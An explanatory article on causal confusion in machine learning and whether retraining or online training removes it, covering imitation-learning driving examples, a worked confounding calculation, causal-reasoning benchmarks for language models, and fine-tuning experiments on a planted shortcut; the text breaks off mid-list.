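# Can continual training in deployment remove causal confusion, or does it only teach new spurious correlations?

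## What causal confusion is and how the question arose

Causal confusion occurs when a machine learning model relies on an input feature as if it caused an outcome, or called for an action, when the two are only correlated in the data. While the correlation holds, this reliance does no harm and ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal it. Errors appear when the correlation weakens or reverses. Developers can keep training a model after they release it (continual training), which raises the question of whether the extra training removes the model's reliance on such features or only fits the model to the next set of correlations.

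*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of causal confusion, a car that learns to brake when its own brake light is on. In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying an expert. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the model is trained on many of the expert's observations and learns to predict the action the expert took after each one. In the example, two networks of the same design learn to drive this way. Model A receives a picture of the windshield and the dashboard, and model B receives the same picture with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when the indicator is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

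The light is a spurious feature, meaning an input feature that predicts the target in some data without causing it. It predicts braking so well because a driver who sees a pedestrian keeps the pedal down for a second or more, and in nearly every frame the camera takes during that time, the light is already on and the driver is still braking. The light is on because the driver was already braking for the pedestrian a moment earlier, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still in the road. A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated. Here the confounder is the previous state of the scene together with the previous action, which model A does not observe because it sees only the current picture.

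Nothing in A's training penalises the mistake. Behavioural cloning is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model f with the lowest average loss on the available data. The average loss is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), aᵢ), where xᵢ is an observation, aᵢ is the expert's action and ℓ measures how far off the prediction was. This average measures prediction error and has no term for why a prediction is correct. A rule based on the light is wrong only at the start and end of each stop. Those frames are few, so they add little to the average loss, but they include every frame in which somebody has to decide to brake. Checking the model on held-out recordings of the same driver does not reveal the mistake either, because the light is just as reliable there.

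When A starts driving, the data change. Any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets is a distribution shift, and here A's own driving causes the shift. In the demonstrations, the light came on because a human driver braked. Now the light is off, so A does not brake, so the light stays off and the car keeps rolling toward the pedestrian. The demonstrations contain this scene only for an instant at a time. The relation between the light and the right action has changed, and a change in the relation between inputs and target is called a concept shift. This relation does not change for a policy that bases its braking on the road ahead, since braking is still the right action when there is a pedestrian.

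De Haan and colleagues make the difference exact with notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In this framework, each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some noise. The expression do(X) means setting X from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, this removes the arrows into X. Suppose the expert brakes in 10 percent of all frames, and in 95 percent of the frames in which the light is on. Then P(brake | light on) is 0.95. If a mechanic wires the light to a switch and turns it on at random moments, the expert ignores it, and P(brake | do(light on)) is 0.10. Model A has learned the first probability but uses it as if it were the second. De Haan and colleagues argue that one can model any shift in the state as an intervention on it, so a policy with the right interventional probabilities is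 robust to such shifts. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, getting these probabilities right requires the correct causal graph, which here means knowing which inputs the expert's action depends on.

### Better predictions, worse driving

The car is a thought experiment, but the pattern it illustrates has a recognisable symptom. A model given more information performs worse once it acts. De Haan and colleagues, who call the fault "causal misidentification", found an example in results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had published on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks with the same architecture learned from overhead images, and one also received a history of the car's past positions.

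| Input | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The network with the history predicted the expert better but drove little more than half as far. The collision counts vary so widely that they are weak evidence on their own. The comparison also doesn't show what in the history made the network drive worse. The obvious candidate is the previous action, because past positions show whether the car was already slowing, and a driver's last action is a very good predictor of the next one.

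De Haan and colleagues tested that suspicion by adding the previous action to the policy's input. They used two standard control problems (getting an underpowered car up a hill, and making a simulated one-legged robot hop) and three Atari games. In the games, they printed a symbol for the last action on the image. In the control problems, they added the action to the list of measurements and gave the comparison policy random noise in its place. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the previous action approached the expert's reward, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the policy shown its last action had a lower validation loss but also a lower score. Because the added symbol was the only difference between the two policies, this is much firmer evidence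 than the driving result, though it concerns a feature that the experimenters added themselves. They then recovered most of the lost reward with their own intervention method.

Causal confusion persists in newer architectures. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a policy with about 84 million parameters that predicts sequences of robot movements from camera images. In simulation, one arm of a two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other arm. Every demonstration also included six irrelevant cubes, always in the same colours and places. The trained policy completed the transfer in 89 percent of attempts with those cubes present, but in only 23 percent when the researchers removed them. Without them, it still touched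 the red cube in 87 percent of attempts but lifted it in only 54 percent. A modified version, Causal-ACT, which chooses image features according to the reward each selection earns, completed the transfer in 82 percent of attempts without the extra cubes.

The robot's case differs a little from the car's because the extra cubes never changed, so they could not correlate with anything the expert did. The training data contained no pictures without them, and some of the fall from 89 to 23 percent may come simply from the unfamiliar view. Another comparison by Chen and colleagues also suggests this. They trained the ordinary policy on demonstrations in which the colours and positions of the extra cubes varied. When there were always six extra cubes, success on the empty table rose only to 34 percent. When there were between one and six, with each number equally likely, it rose to 91 percent.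 Breaking the link between particular cubes and the task helped far less than training the policy on tables that looked more like the one it would face. Still, the policy plainly depended on objects that should have made no difference, and testing it with those objects present did not reveal this.

### The exchange of 2022

The ordinary policy received no further training after the shift in any of these experiments. The question of whether more training would have removed its causal confusion came up in a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. On 20 June 2022, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, and Robert Kirk, a doctoral student at University College London, posted an essay there titled *Causal Confusion as an Argument Against the Scaling Hypothesis*. The scaling hypothesis is that ever larger models, trained by ERM on ever larger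 fixed datasets, will become generally competent. Krueger and Kirk argued that such training leaves models causally confused no matter how much data it uses, and that the confusion does the most damage when people use a model built for prediction to take actions.

They had anticipated the obvious objection that developers could keep fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new data) during deployment, so that no input would be truly new to it. They thought this might be enough for a model that only makes predictions, but were unsure whether it would keep up with the sudden shifts that follow when a model starts to act.

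A commenter objected that the model might fail at first because it is confused, then learn from making decisions to avoid the confusion, and no longer be confused after that. The commenter guessed that the authors expected only partial unlearning, with enough confusion left each time for the model to fail again at the next shift, and asked why they believed this.

Kirk answered that further fine-tuning might not remove the confusion and might instead "help the model learn the (new) spurious correlations", so that it would still do well on the test data. He was assuming an ERM-like method, such as applying the original training objective to the new data. He said it would be better to train the model online in its deployment environment, if possible, but that whether this would be enough was an open question.

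Kirk's reply is a hedged conjecture with no experiment behind it, and it does not fully answer the commenter's challenge, because it does not explain why a network that has just lost one shortcut should pick up another when it could learn the real cause. But it usefully shifted the dispute from how much further training a model gets to what sort of data the training uses. Elsewhere in the same thread, Kirk gave a reason why the sort of data should matter. Another reader had objected that a deep network can infer hidden variables for itself. Kirk replied that it can hypothesise them but cannot determine which are correct without interventional data or labels identifying which environment each example came from. The same contrast appears in a later essay, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*. A language model learns to predict a static dataset, P(X | Y), but to deal with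 users and the world it needs P(X | do(A)), the consequences of its own action A.

### Retraining and online training

Kirk's condition distinguishes two kinds of continual training. From here on, "retraining" means supervised training with an ERM objective on data logged after a shift. Online training uses data that the current model's actions help produce.

Suppose the car's maker moves the software to an electric car whose dashboard has no brake indicator but does have a green symbol that comes on when the battery recharges, as it does during braking. Human drivers record some trips in the new car, and the maker retrains model A on the recordings. A can no longer use the old light, but it may learn to watch the green symbol instead of the road. The symbol predicts braking about as well as the light did, so watching the road would reduce the average loss little more than watching the symbol.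 If A learns to rely on the symbol, it will do well on the new recordings and fail in traffic just as it did before. This is the outcome Kirk had in mind, but it is not inevitable. If the symbol also came on whenever the car coasted downhill, a policy that relied on it would make many errors on the recordings, and retraining would make A rely on it less.

In online training, A drives the original car itself while an instructor on board records what it should have done. When A approaches a pedestrian with the light off and fails to brake, the instructor records "brake". Frames like this were rare in the demonstrations, but A's own mistakes now produce many of them, so relying on the light raises its training error. Researchers call learning from situations the learner itself brought about on-policy, and learning from situations another actor brought about off-policy.

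A's driving can't expose every error, though. If A has learned to brake for painted crossings instead of the people on them, its own driving may never create situations that separate the two, because how the car brakes doesn't affect where people cross the street. The distinction between the two kinds of training is also less clear in practice, because the logs a company collects for retraining often contain situations that an earlier version of its model helped create.

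### Three tests of removal

Whether continual training removes causal confusion depends on what counts as removal. The weakest standard is that the model is right on the new data. Developers usually check this when they retrain a model after a shift, and a model that fails has not adapted. The car that relies on the green symbol passes this check, but a pass doesn't settle the dispute between Kirk and the commenter, because both expect the retrained model to pass.

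A stricter criterion is that the model stays right after the next shift, before anyone retrains it. If the retrained driving model is moved to a third vehicle with neither the light nor the symbol, a policy that depended on the symbol will no longer brake. But the shift has to change the suspected feature. If the third vehicle has the same green symbol, the confused model passes by luck. Failure is also ambiguous, as with the robot arms, because a model can fail on an unfamiliar image without having mistaken anything in it for a cause.

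A counterfactual test gives the most direct evidence. It changes one feature of an input, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the model's output changes. If a frame shows a pedestrian ahead and the light on, the model should still brake when the light is switched off in the picture, but not when the pedestrian is removed and the light is left on. A model free of causal confusion should also predict the effects of actions correctly. If it predicts that unscrewing the bulb will stop the car from braking, it still treats the light as a cause of braking, however it behaves in traffic. These two checks together form the third test, though a model may pass one and fail the other.

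Kirk remarked in the same discussion that models can be more or less causally confused. Each test can reflect this, because the size of the drop in accuracy, or of the change in output, measures how much the model still relies on the spurious feature. The counterfactual test is the hardest to carry out. On a dashboard it takes one switch, but in a photograph of a street it is difficult to alter one thing and nothing else. A model that passes has been tested only on the features that somebody thought to alter.

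## The argument that retraining leaves the confusion in place

Kirk's remark about fine-tuning carries his and Krueger's argument about fixed datasets over to retraining, because retraining applies the same objective to newer data. Written out, the extended argument has four steps:

1. With enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM fits P(Y | X), the probability of the target Y among the cases where the input X has a given value.
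2. If a hidden confounder Z influences both X and Y, P(Y | X) generally differs from the interventional probability P(Y | do(X)).
3. A shift in how often Z occurs changes P(Y | X), so the model's predictions go wrong.
4. Retraining fits the new P(Y | X), and the predictions come right again.

Nothing in these steps moves the model toward P(Y | do(X)), so the causal error can survive the retraining, though the argument doesn't show that it must. The argument is also slightly idealised, because a real network only comes close to the rule with the lowest expected loss, and only with plenty of data. For squared error and cross-entropy, the two usual losses, that rule outputs the true conditional probability.

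### Shorts and ice cream

In the essay's example, sunny weather (Z) leads a person both to wear shorts (X) and to buy ice cream (Y). The model's data include the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. Krueger and Kirk guess that wearing shorts has a weak effect on buying ice cream, perhaps a negative one, since someone in shorts is already cooler. This section assumes the effect is zero to simplify the arithmetic.

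The essay puts the chance of ice cream at 0.9 on sunny days and 0.25 on other days. Suppose also that 70 percent of days are sunny, and that the person wears shorts on 80 percent of sunny days and 10 percent of other days. Then out of 100 days, the person wears shorts on 59, and 56 of those are sunny. The chance of ice cream on a day with shorts is (56 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.25) / 59, or 0.87. Only 14 of the 41 days without shorts are sunny, so the chance on those days is 0.47. ERM learns these two numbers. Anyone who interprets the difference as a causal effect will conclude that putting on shorts raises the chance of ice cream by 40 percentage points.

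Now the person moves to a town where 20 percent of days are sunny. The model's forecasts are too high, so its developers retrain it on records from the new town.

| Training data | Learned, with shorts | Learned, without shorts | Gap | True probability if somebody else picks the clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny town (70% sunny days) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.705 |
| Cloudy town (20%) | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
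| Both towns in equal parts (45%) | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Retraining on data from the cloudy town corrects both forecasts but leaves the gap between them near 0.40, when the true effect is 0. A shopkeeper who used the retrained model to plan a giveaway of shorts would lose as much money as with the original model.

The gap barely moves partly because of which numbers happened to be chosen. It is the difference that sun makes to ice cream (0.65) multiplied by (P(sun | shorts) − P(sun | no shorts)), so it depends on how well clothes predict the weather. It peaks at about 0.46 when a little under half of all days are sunny, and falls to 0.12 when 95 percent are. A model retrained in a very sunny place would therefore look much less confused. But the gap is small there only because the weather hardly varies, and retraining in a mixed climate would widen it again.

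Retraining would even replace a causally correct model. In the cloudy town, a model that ignores shorts and always predicts the average rate of 0.38 has a mean squared error of 0.236. The model that uses shorts has an error of 0.207, so ERM selects it. This is sensible for forecasting, because shorts are good evidence of sun, but using the forecast to choose an action is a mistake.

The essay miscalculates P(Y=1 | X=1) here by weighting the sunny and dull cases by P(Z), the overall share of each kind of day. An observed conditional needs the weights P(Z | X=1), because sunny days are more common among days with shorts than among all days. With the essay's weights, the formula gives 0.705 in the sunny town, with or without shorts. This is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the chance of ice cream if someone else picks the shorts and the weather stays the same, and it is the quantity the confused model gets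 wrong.

The conclusion still holds despite the mistake, because the correct conditional probability depends on the climate too. But the interventional probability also changes in the corrected numbers, from 0.705 to 0.38, and only the effect of shorts stays the same. Even a model with no causal error would therefore need retraining after the move, to learn that ice cream is rarer in the new town.

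Krueger and Kirk add that including data from the new location isn't enough, because the old data still affect the average. The table's last row supports this, since a model trained on both towns overestimates ice cream in the cloudy one and has a wider gap than in either town alone. They suggest environment labels, which let ERM fit each town separately. This corrects the forecasts, but the gap inside each town is still 0.40. Labels help with the causal error only if the training method uses them to look for relations that hold across environments, which plain ERM doesn't do.

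### What the new data do to the feature

After the move to the cloudy town, shorts were still a good sign of sun. Other shifts change how well shorts predict sun, and that changes the outcome of retraining.

| What happens to the feature | Example | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The link stays | More records from the sunny town | 0.40 |
| The link changes | Only 20 percent of days are sunny | 0.40 |
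| The link reverses | People wear shorts on 10 percent of sunny days and 80 percent of dull ones | −0.45 |
| The feature disappears | Nobody in the new records wears shorts | The data leave it open |
| The feature becomes independent of the target, and the true cause is visible | People choose clothes without regard to the weather, and the records include the weather | 0 |

When the link stays, retraining only makes the estimates of 0.87 and 0.47 more precise.

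The correlation might reverse in a town where people cover their legs against the sun (with 70 percent sunny days, as before). The model then learns 0.40 with shorts and 0.84 without, as if shorts put people off ice cream. This is the clearest case of what Kirk feared. The old error is gone, so a developer who tests only for it will find nothing wrong, but the model now has an equally large error in the opposite direction. If the developers pooled equal parts of the two sunny towns' records, shorts would appear on 45 percent of both sunny and dull days, and the gap would be zero. This requires exactly the right proportions, which nobody retraining on ordinary logs would choose on purpose.

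If shorts disappear from the records, the loss is the same whatever the model would have predicted for someone in shorts. In a linear model, the update to an input's weight is proportional to the input's value, so the weight of an input that is always 0 never changes, apart from any general shrinking of weights that the developers build in. The model's old reliance on shorts can therefore remain and affect its predictions when shorts reappear. Meanwhile, if the records mention sunglasses, the model will learn to use those as evidence about the weather.

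ERM removes the error by itself only in the table's last case, where the weather is in the data and clothes don't depend on it. Once the weather is in the data, shorts add no information, and the rule with the lowest loss predicts 0.9 on sunny days and 0.25 on dull ones, whatever the person is wearing. If clothes no longer depend on the weather but the weather stays hidden, the model stops relying on shorts but can start relying on sunglasses. If the weather is visible but people still dress for it, the best rule ignores shorts, but the model has few examples to learn this from. In the cloudy town, shorts and sun don't match on only 12 percent of days, compared with half if people chose their clothes by coin toss. A short round of retraining may end well before a network that already relies on shorts reaches the best rule.

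This explains why a network that has just lost one shortcut picks up another, which Kirk's answer to the commenter did not. As long as the cause is hidden, using the next-best sign of it lowers the loss. The commenter's expectation is reasonable for shifts that expose the cause and break its link with the shortcut. It is much less reasonable for the routine shifts after which developers retrain, because a new climate, customer base or car doesn't make the cause any more visible.

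### How hidden the cause is

Everything so far assumes that the model can't tell whether the sun is out. The reader who objected that deep networks infer hidden variables was disputing this assumption, and the objection is reasonable for large models trained on rich data.

Suppose the cloudy town's records also mention sunglasses, sunscreen, a sun hat, sandals and a parasol. Each is as closely tied to the weather as shorts are, and none affects the others. When four of these five signs point to sun, sunny weather is already nearly certain, so adding shorts raises the model's forecast by only 0.01. The forecasts also become less sensitive to the climate, because strong evidence about today's weather outweighs the town's average. A shift in Z then does little harm. The problem remains on days when the signs conflict. For example, if only two of the five point to sun, shorts raise the forecast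 by 0.36.

The causal error has also moved somewhere harder to check. Testing one feature at a time will usually show almost no reliance on shorts. But if a sponsor hands out all six items on a dull day, the model will predict ice cream with probability of about 0.90, when the true probability is 0.25.

Kirk held that a network can't confirm a hidden variable without interventions or environment labels. When the reader mentioned Gregor Mendel, who inferred the existence of inherited factors long before anyone could alter them, Kirk answered that Mendel had needed interventions too. That is fair, since Mendel chose which pea plants to cross. But a model may do well using a hidden variable it can't confirm.

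Another reader argued that compression would remove the confusion. A large model has to summarise a vast amount of data with a limited number of parameters. The reader suggested that shallow patterns such as "shorts lead to ice cream" compress the data poorly, so as models improve they should discard those patterns and keep the true structure.

Counting parameters shows when this would work. A table of every combination of shorts and ice cream needs three numbers. A description that includes the sun needs five: how often it shines, and how often each of the two things happens in each kind of weather. Leaving out the sun is shorter here, but with three observed variables both descriptions need seven numbers. With four, the description that includes the sun needs 9 numbers and the table needs 15. With ice cream and all six signs of sun, the difference is 15 against 127. So compression favours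 the true cause when the data contain many of its effects, and the shortcut when they contain few. A developer who retrains on a log with only a handful of columns is in the unfavourable case, and this simple count doesn't carry over directly to real networks. In the essay, Krueger and Kirk had already considered a version of this view, that a good causal model may be the simplest explanation of the data, and they called it speculative but didn't dismiss it.

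Even a model that has learned the sun's role will keep inferring sun from shorts, as it should when it forecasts. Another reader in the thread thought that networks would learn both causal and spurious relations, because both reduce the loss. Such a model knows enough to judge what giving away shorts would do. It is confused only if it applies the forecasting rule to a question about an action, and the forecasting loss does not directly train it to treat such questions differently.

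### Learning causes from text

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, objected in the thread that language models can learn about causes from text. Their training data contain particular causal facts, such as that the moon causes tides, and general lessons, such as that correlation isn't causation. Evans argued that a model has to learn some of both to predict such text well, and might then make sensible guesses about what will happen when it starts to act. He expected a smaller amount of reinforcement learning from real interaction to improve those guesses. He added that most of his own causal knowledge came from books rather than from experiments he had run.

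One of the essay's authors agreed that models would probably learn to imitate human talk about causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning, but he doubted that a reasonable amount of scaling would make the reasoning robust. He doubted even more that a model would apply what it had read to its own internal reasoning, and wanted to see a demonstration of when models "internalize explicitly stated knowledge". Another reader disputed the comparison with books, arguing that babies run experiments all day by dropping things and testing their parents. Evans replied that those experiments mostly teach simple physics. He thought people readily infer false causes among three or more uncertain variables unless someone has taught them better.

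There is also a theoretical objection to Evans. Judea Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data, with no reference to the world outside the data, can learn only associations, whatever its objective. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) makes a similar case about language models. They factor the probability of a text by word order, whereas a causal model factors probabilities by cause and effect, so a language model's causal conclusions have no theoretical justification.

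Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how far the limit extends. Their agents learned only by imitating recordings of an expert. In each episode, a new causal graph linked five variables, A through E. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn to see what it affected, then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and took the best action. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the trained agents act in new graphs where D was the strongest influence on E.

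The agent experimented, found the link, used it, and earned nearly the optimal reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value or choosing the variable most correlated with the goal. In a version with ten variables, five relevant, the agent also learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, including in combinations absent from training.

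These agents had learned a procedure for finding causes, but they still had to carry it out. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experimental phase from both training and testing, performance fell sharply. When they replaced it with a phase in which the agent could only watch, performance was better than with no such phase but still much worse than when the agent could intervene. Generalisation to new graph structures also depended on how varied the training data was. It was weaker with 428 possible structures than with the 1,277 used in the main experiments, and it was poor with 195.

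Another of their experiments is more like the shorts example. An agent had to pick up an object that differed from all the others. In training, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards alone couldn't show which property counted. Some agents also learned to predict a written explanation of each outcome, which mentioned a particular property, such as shape or texture. When different objects were later unique in each property, these agents chose by the property their explanations had mentioned. Explanations can therefore resolve the ambiguity in confounded data, but a wrong explanation would presumably teach the wrong rule just as well.

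Lampinen and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, which had learned only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which one of two properties mattered, then a new game in which a third property mattered. The model could run the experiments and draw the right conclusion only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

In their words, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational", because it can include records of other people's experiments. Pearl's limit applies to data in which nobody intervened, but a good deal of text and some company logs record interventions. The argument that retraining leaves the confusion in place still holds if the car maker's logs contain only ordinary driving. But if they include engineers switching the dashboard light on and off, with notes on what happened, they give ERM information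 that ordinary driving doesn't contain, without the car having to act at all.

The evidence comes from simple settings, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. The graphs had a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and there were few possible experiments. The researchers don't regard passive learning as equal to active learning, and they expect models with some active training to be more robust. They refute the broad claim that imitation can never teach a usable method for finding causes, but they don't show that reading about experiments will make a model stop relying on a shortcut it already has.

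### Larger imitators

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct claim for scale. The researchers collected more than 8,300 hours of human play and used behavioural cloning to train models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to play 3D video games such as Doom and Quake. Each model received the screen images and its own previous actions, so it could learn to copy its last action instead of responding to the screen, the error that de Haan and colleagues found. Early versions trained on little data had this problem severely. The researchers report that more data and a change in how the model produces its actions made the error much rarer, and they conclude that scaling up may be a practical answer to causal confusion.

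The first experiment used a toy version of the brake light. The model's inputs are whether there is an obstacle, whether the light is on from the previous step, and three channels of random noise. It learns from a driver who brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. The test compares how likely the model is to brake when there is an obstacle and the light is off with how likely it is to brake when the light is on and there is no obstacle. Networks with at least one nonlinear layer learned to brake for the obstacle, and deeper ones learned it faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have solved the problem perfectly. So training can fail to find a correct rule even when one exists and has the lowest possible loss.

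In the toy problem, though, the true cause is observable. A rule based on the obstacle makes no errors, while a rule based on the light is wrong whenever an obstacle appears or goes away, so ERM favours the obstacle rule. The experiment shows that bigger networks learn this rule sooner, but it doesn't test the hidden confounder on which Krueger and Kirk's argument depends.

For the full-sized models, Yue and colleagues devised a "causality score". They replaced about half of the images in a sequence with images from other scenes of the same game, kept the recorded actions the same, and measured how much the model's output changed. The score rose with model size and with the amount of data, except when data were very scarce. A model that only copies its last action would score close to zero, so the result is good evidence that larger models copy less.

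But the score measures whether a model uses the images, not whether it uses the right things in them. A driving network that relied on a brake light on the dashboard would score well, because the light is in the picture. The score also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit and their predictions on new recordings had stopped improving. Human judges preferred the larger models' play, which suggests that these models act better overall, though size could improve aiming and steering without reducing causal confusion. All the models learned from a fixed collection, so the study compares amounts of training and provides little evidence about retraining after a shift.

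### Language models that must find the cause

Language models now answer many causal questions correctly, but it is hard to tell whether they work out the answers or remember them. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier successes often relied on the names of the variables. A model asked whether altitude causes temperature can answer from what it has read, but it can't do this when the variables have no names. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models of the GPT-4 generation did well on widely discussed topics and much worse on a new set of questions, CausalProbe 2024. Both findings fit Evans's picture of models that learn causal facts from text, and suggest that knowing these facts doesn't automatically give a model a way to find new ones.

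Few tests have let models intervene. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) lists limited attention to interventions and counterfactuals among the field's main gaps. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with a benchmark that places language models in simulated systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, where a hidden causal model determines the result of every measurement and intervention.

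In one part, the question specifies the cause and effect, and the model gathers data to answer it. On the simplest questions, nine of 17 models scored at least 96 percent. In the other part, output has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. It can adjust about 25 controls. The names are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so a model can't rely on what it has read about greenhouses.

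The scores fell steeply here. A run counted as a success if the repair recovered at least 90 percent of the possible improvement and the model explained the cause correctly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model stayed below 4 percent, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at the more advanced named questions.

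Several of the simulated systems contain the traps this section has described. In some, a confounded signal looks like the cause. In others, the confounder makes a control appear to work in the wrong direction, as in the town where people wear shorts on dull days. Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on 60 systems of each kind and found a working repair in 53 percent of the first kind and 38 percent of the second. When a model had tried a working repair, it recommended that repair 95 percent of the time, so the models weren't relying only on correlations. They more often failed because they tested the wrong control, or tested the right one in the wrong direction or at the wrong dose.

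Some of the shortfall is unrelated to causal reasoning. Models had to carry their findings from turn to turn in their own notes, and GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 41 to 56 percent when it could see the whole history instead. A simple script did nearly as well as the best model, finding a working repair in 51 percent of systems against the model's 53 percent. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, which worked well for choosing candidates because it tested them by experiment before acting.

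These models' weights stayed the same throughout, so anything they learned about a greenhouse was only in their notes. Developers could retrain a model on the transcripts, which would contain interventions, results and explanations, much like the recordings Lampinen's agents learned from. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues measured only how well existing models investigate, and did not test this kind of retraining.

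## Unlearning a spurious feature or merely hiding it

The objective and the data determine which rule a network would learn with unlimited training. Fine-tuning is brief and starts from a network that already works, often by relying on a shortcut. Whether a round of fine-tuning removes that shortcut therefore also depends on where the weights start and how far they move.

### Why gradients can leave a shortcut alone

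As with the shorts that vanished from the records, new data that lack a feature never penalise a model for relying on it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, extend this point from single inputs to combinations of them, using a linear classifier with weights w. When it trains on an input xᵢ with label yᵢ, the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

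where σ turns the score w·xᵢ into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, so each update moves the weights along xᵢ. All the updates together can move them only within the span of the new inputs, which means the directions one can reach by scaling and adding those inputs. If a direction v is at right angles to every new input, w·v is the same after training as before. An input that is always 0 is the simplest case, but such directions exist whenever there are fewer examples than input dimensions. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so 2,500 such photographs leave at least 572 directions untouched.

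Deep networks offer no such guarantee, because a change in one layer alters what the later layers receive. But they can still keep a shortcut because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually fine-tune with a much lower rate than they used at first, to preserve what the network has learned. If the network already does fairly well on the new data, small adjustments bring the loss down, the gradients shrink, and the weights settle close to the old solution.

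### The box in the photograph

Krueger and his coauthors tested this a year after his essay, in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023). They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes and cats. They set aside 2,500 training images and added a 3-by-3-pixel box to a fixed share of the other 47,500. The box's position depended on the class, so a network could identify the class from it. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on the 47,500 images and then fine-tuned it on the 2,500 they had set aside, none of which had a box.

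They then applied a counterfactual test with four versions of the test images. The first has no box, the second has a box in the position that matches the class, and the third has a box in a random position. In the fourth, the box stays where it was but the photograph behind it changes to a random one. An answer on this version counts as correct if it matches the box. A network that ignores the box should score about the same on the first three versions and about 10 percent, the rate for guessing, on the fourth.

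The table gives accuracy in percent for networks whose original training data had the box in 60 percent of images.

| Training on the 2,500 clean images | No box | Matching box | Random box | Random photograph, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
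| Last layer first, then the whole network | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Training a new network from scratch | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

After fine-tuning at the medium rate, the network recognises three quarters of the clean photographs. But adding a box in the wrong place, covering nine of the 1,024 pixels, lowers its accuracy to 23.6 percent, and it usually gives the answer that matches the box. A developer who checked only accuracy on the new data would rank this network slightly above the repaired one in the fifth row.

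The clean images contain no boxes, so this is the case where the feature disappears from the new data. The experiment shows that a network can improve at the real task without losing the shortcut. It doesn't show what fine-tuning would do with images in which the box is present but uninformative.

### When fine-tuning did change the network

Two conditions did lead to a real change. The first was a large learning rate. It made fine-tuned networks insensitive to the box, but training on only 2,500 images at that rate often left them with poor accuracy on clean photographs. Lubana and colleagues say that such a large rate makes fine-tuning essentially equivalent to starting again. The last row of the table shows that a new network does not rely on the box but recognises only 47.5 percent of the photographs. The confused network's original training had added almost 30 percentage points of accuracy,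 which a developer would want to keep.

The second was a perfectly predictive cue. When every original training image had a matching box, the network learned nothing useful about the objects themselves, so it had nothing to adapt when the boxes disappeared. Even a small learning rate then forced it to learn a new way of classifying. The CIFAR-10 results show a milder version of this. As the share of images with a box rose from 60 to 90 percent, accuracy with a random box after medium-rate fine-tuning rose from 23.6 to 49.6 percent. The other two datasets don't show this pattern clearly. Still, it makes sense that a network that has learned both the shortcut and the real features is most likely to keep the shortcut, because it can handle the new data without changing much.

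Lubana and colleagues relate these results to the geometry of the loss. The weights before fine-tuning, θ_C, and after it, θ, are linearly connected if the loss on the original data stays low along the straight line between them. A rise in the loss along that line is called a barrier. They conjecture that two solutions must rely on different features if there is a barrier between them even after allowing for reordered neurons. In their experiments, small and medium learning rates usually left the network linearly connected to its old solution and about as sensitive to the box as before. They don't claim that linearly connected networks always rely on the same features, and they mention exceptions.

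Their repair method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately creates a barrier. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- **Classification loss.** This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean images.
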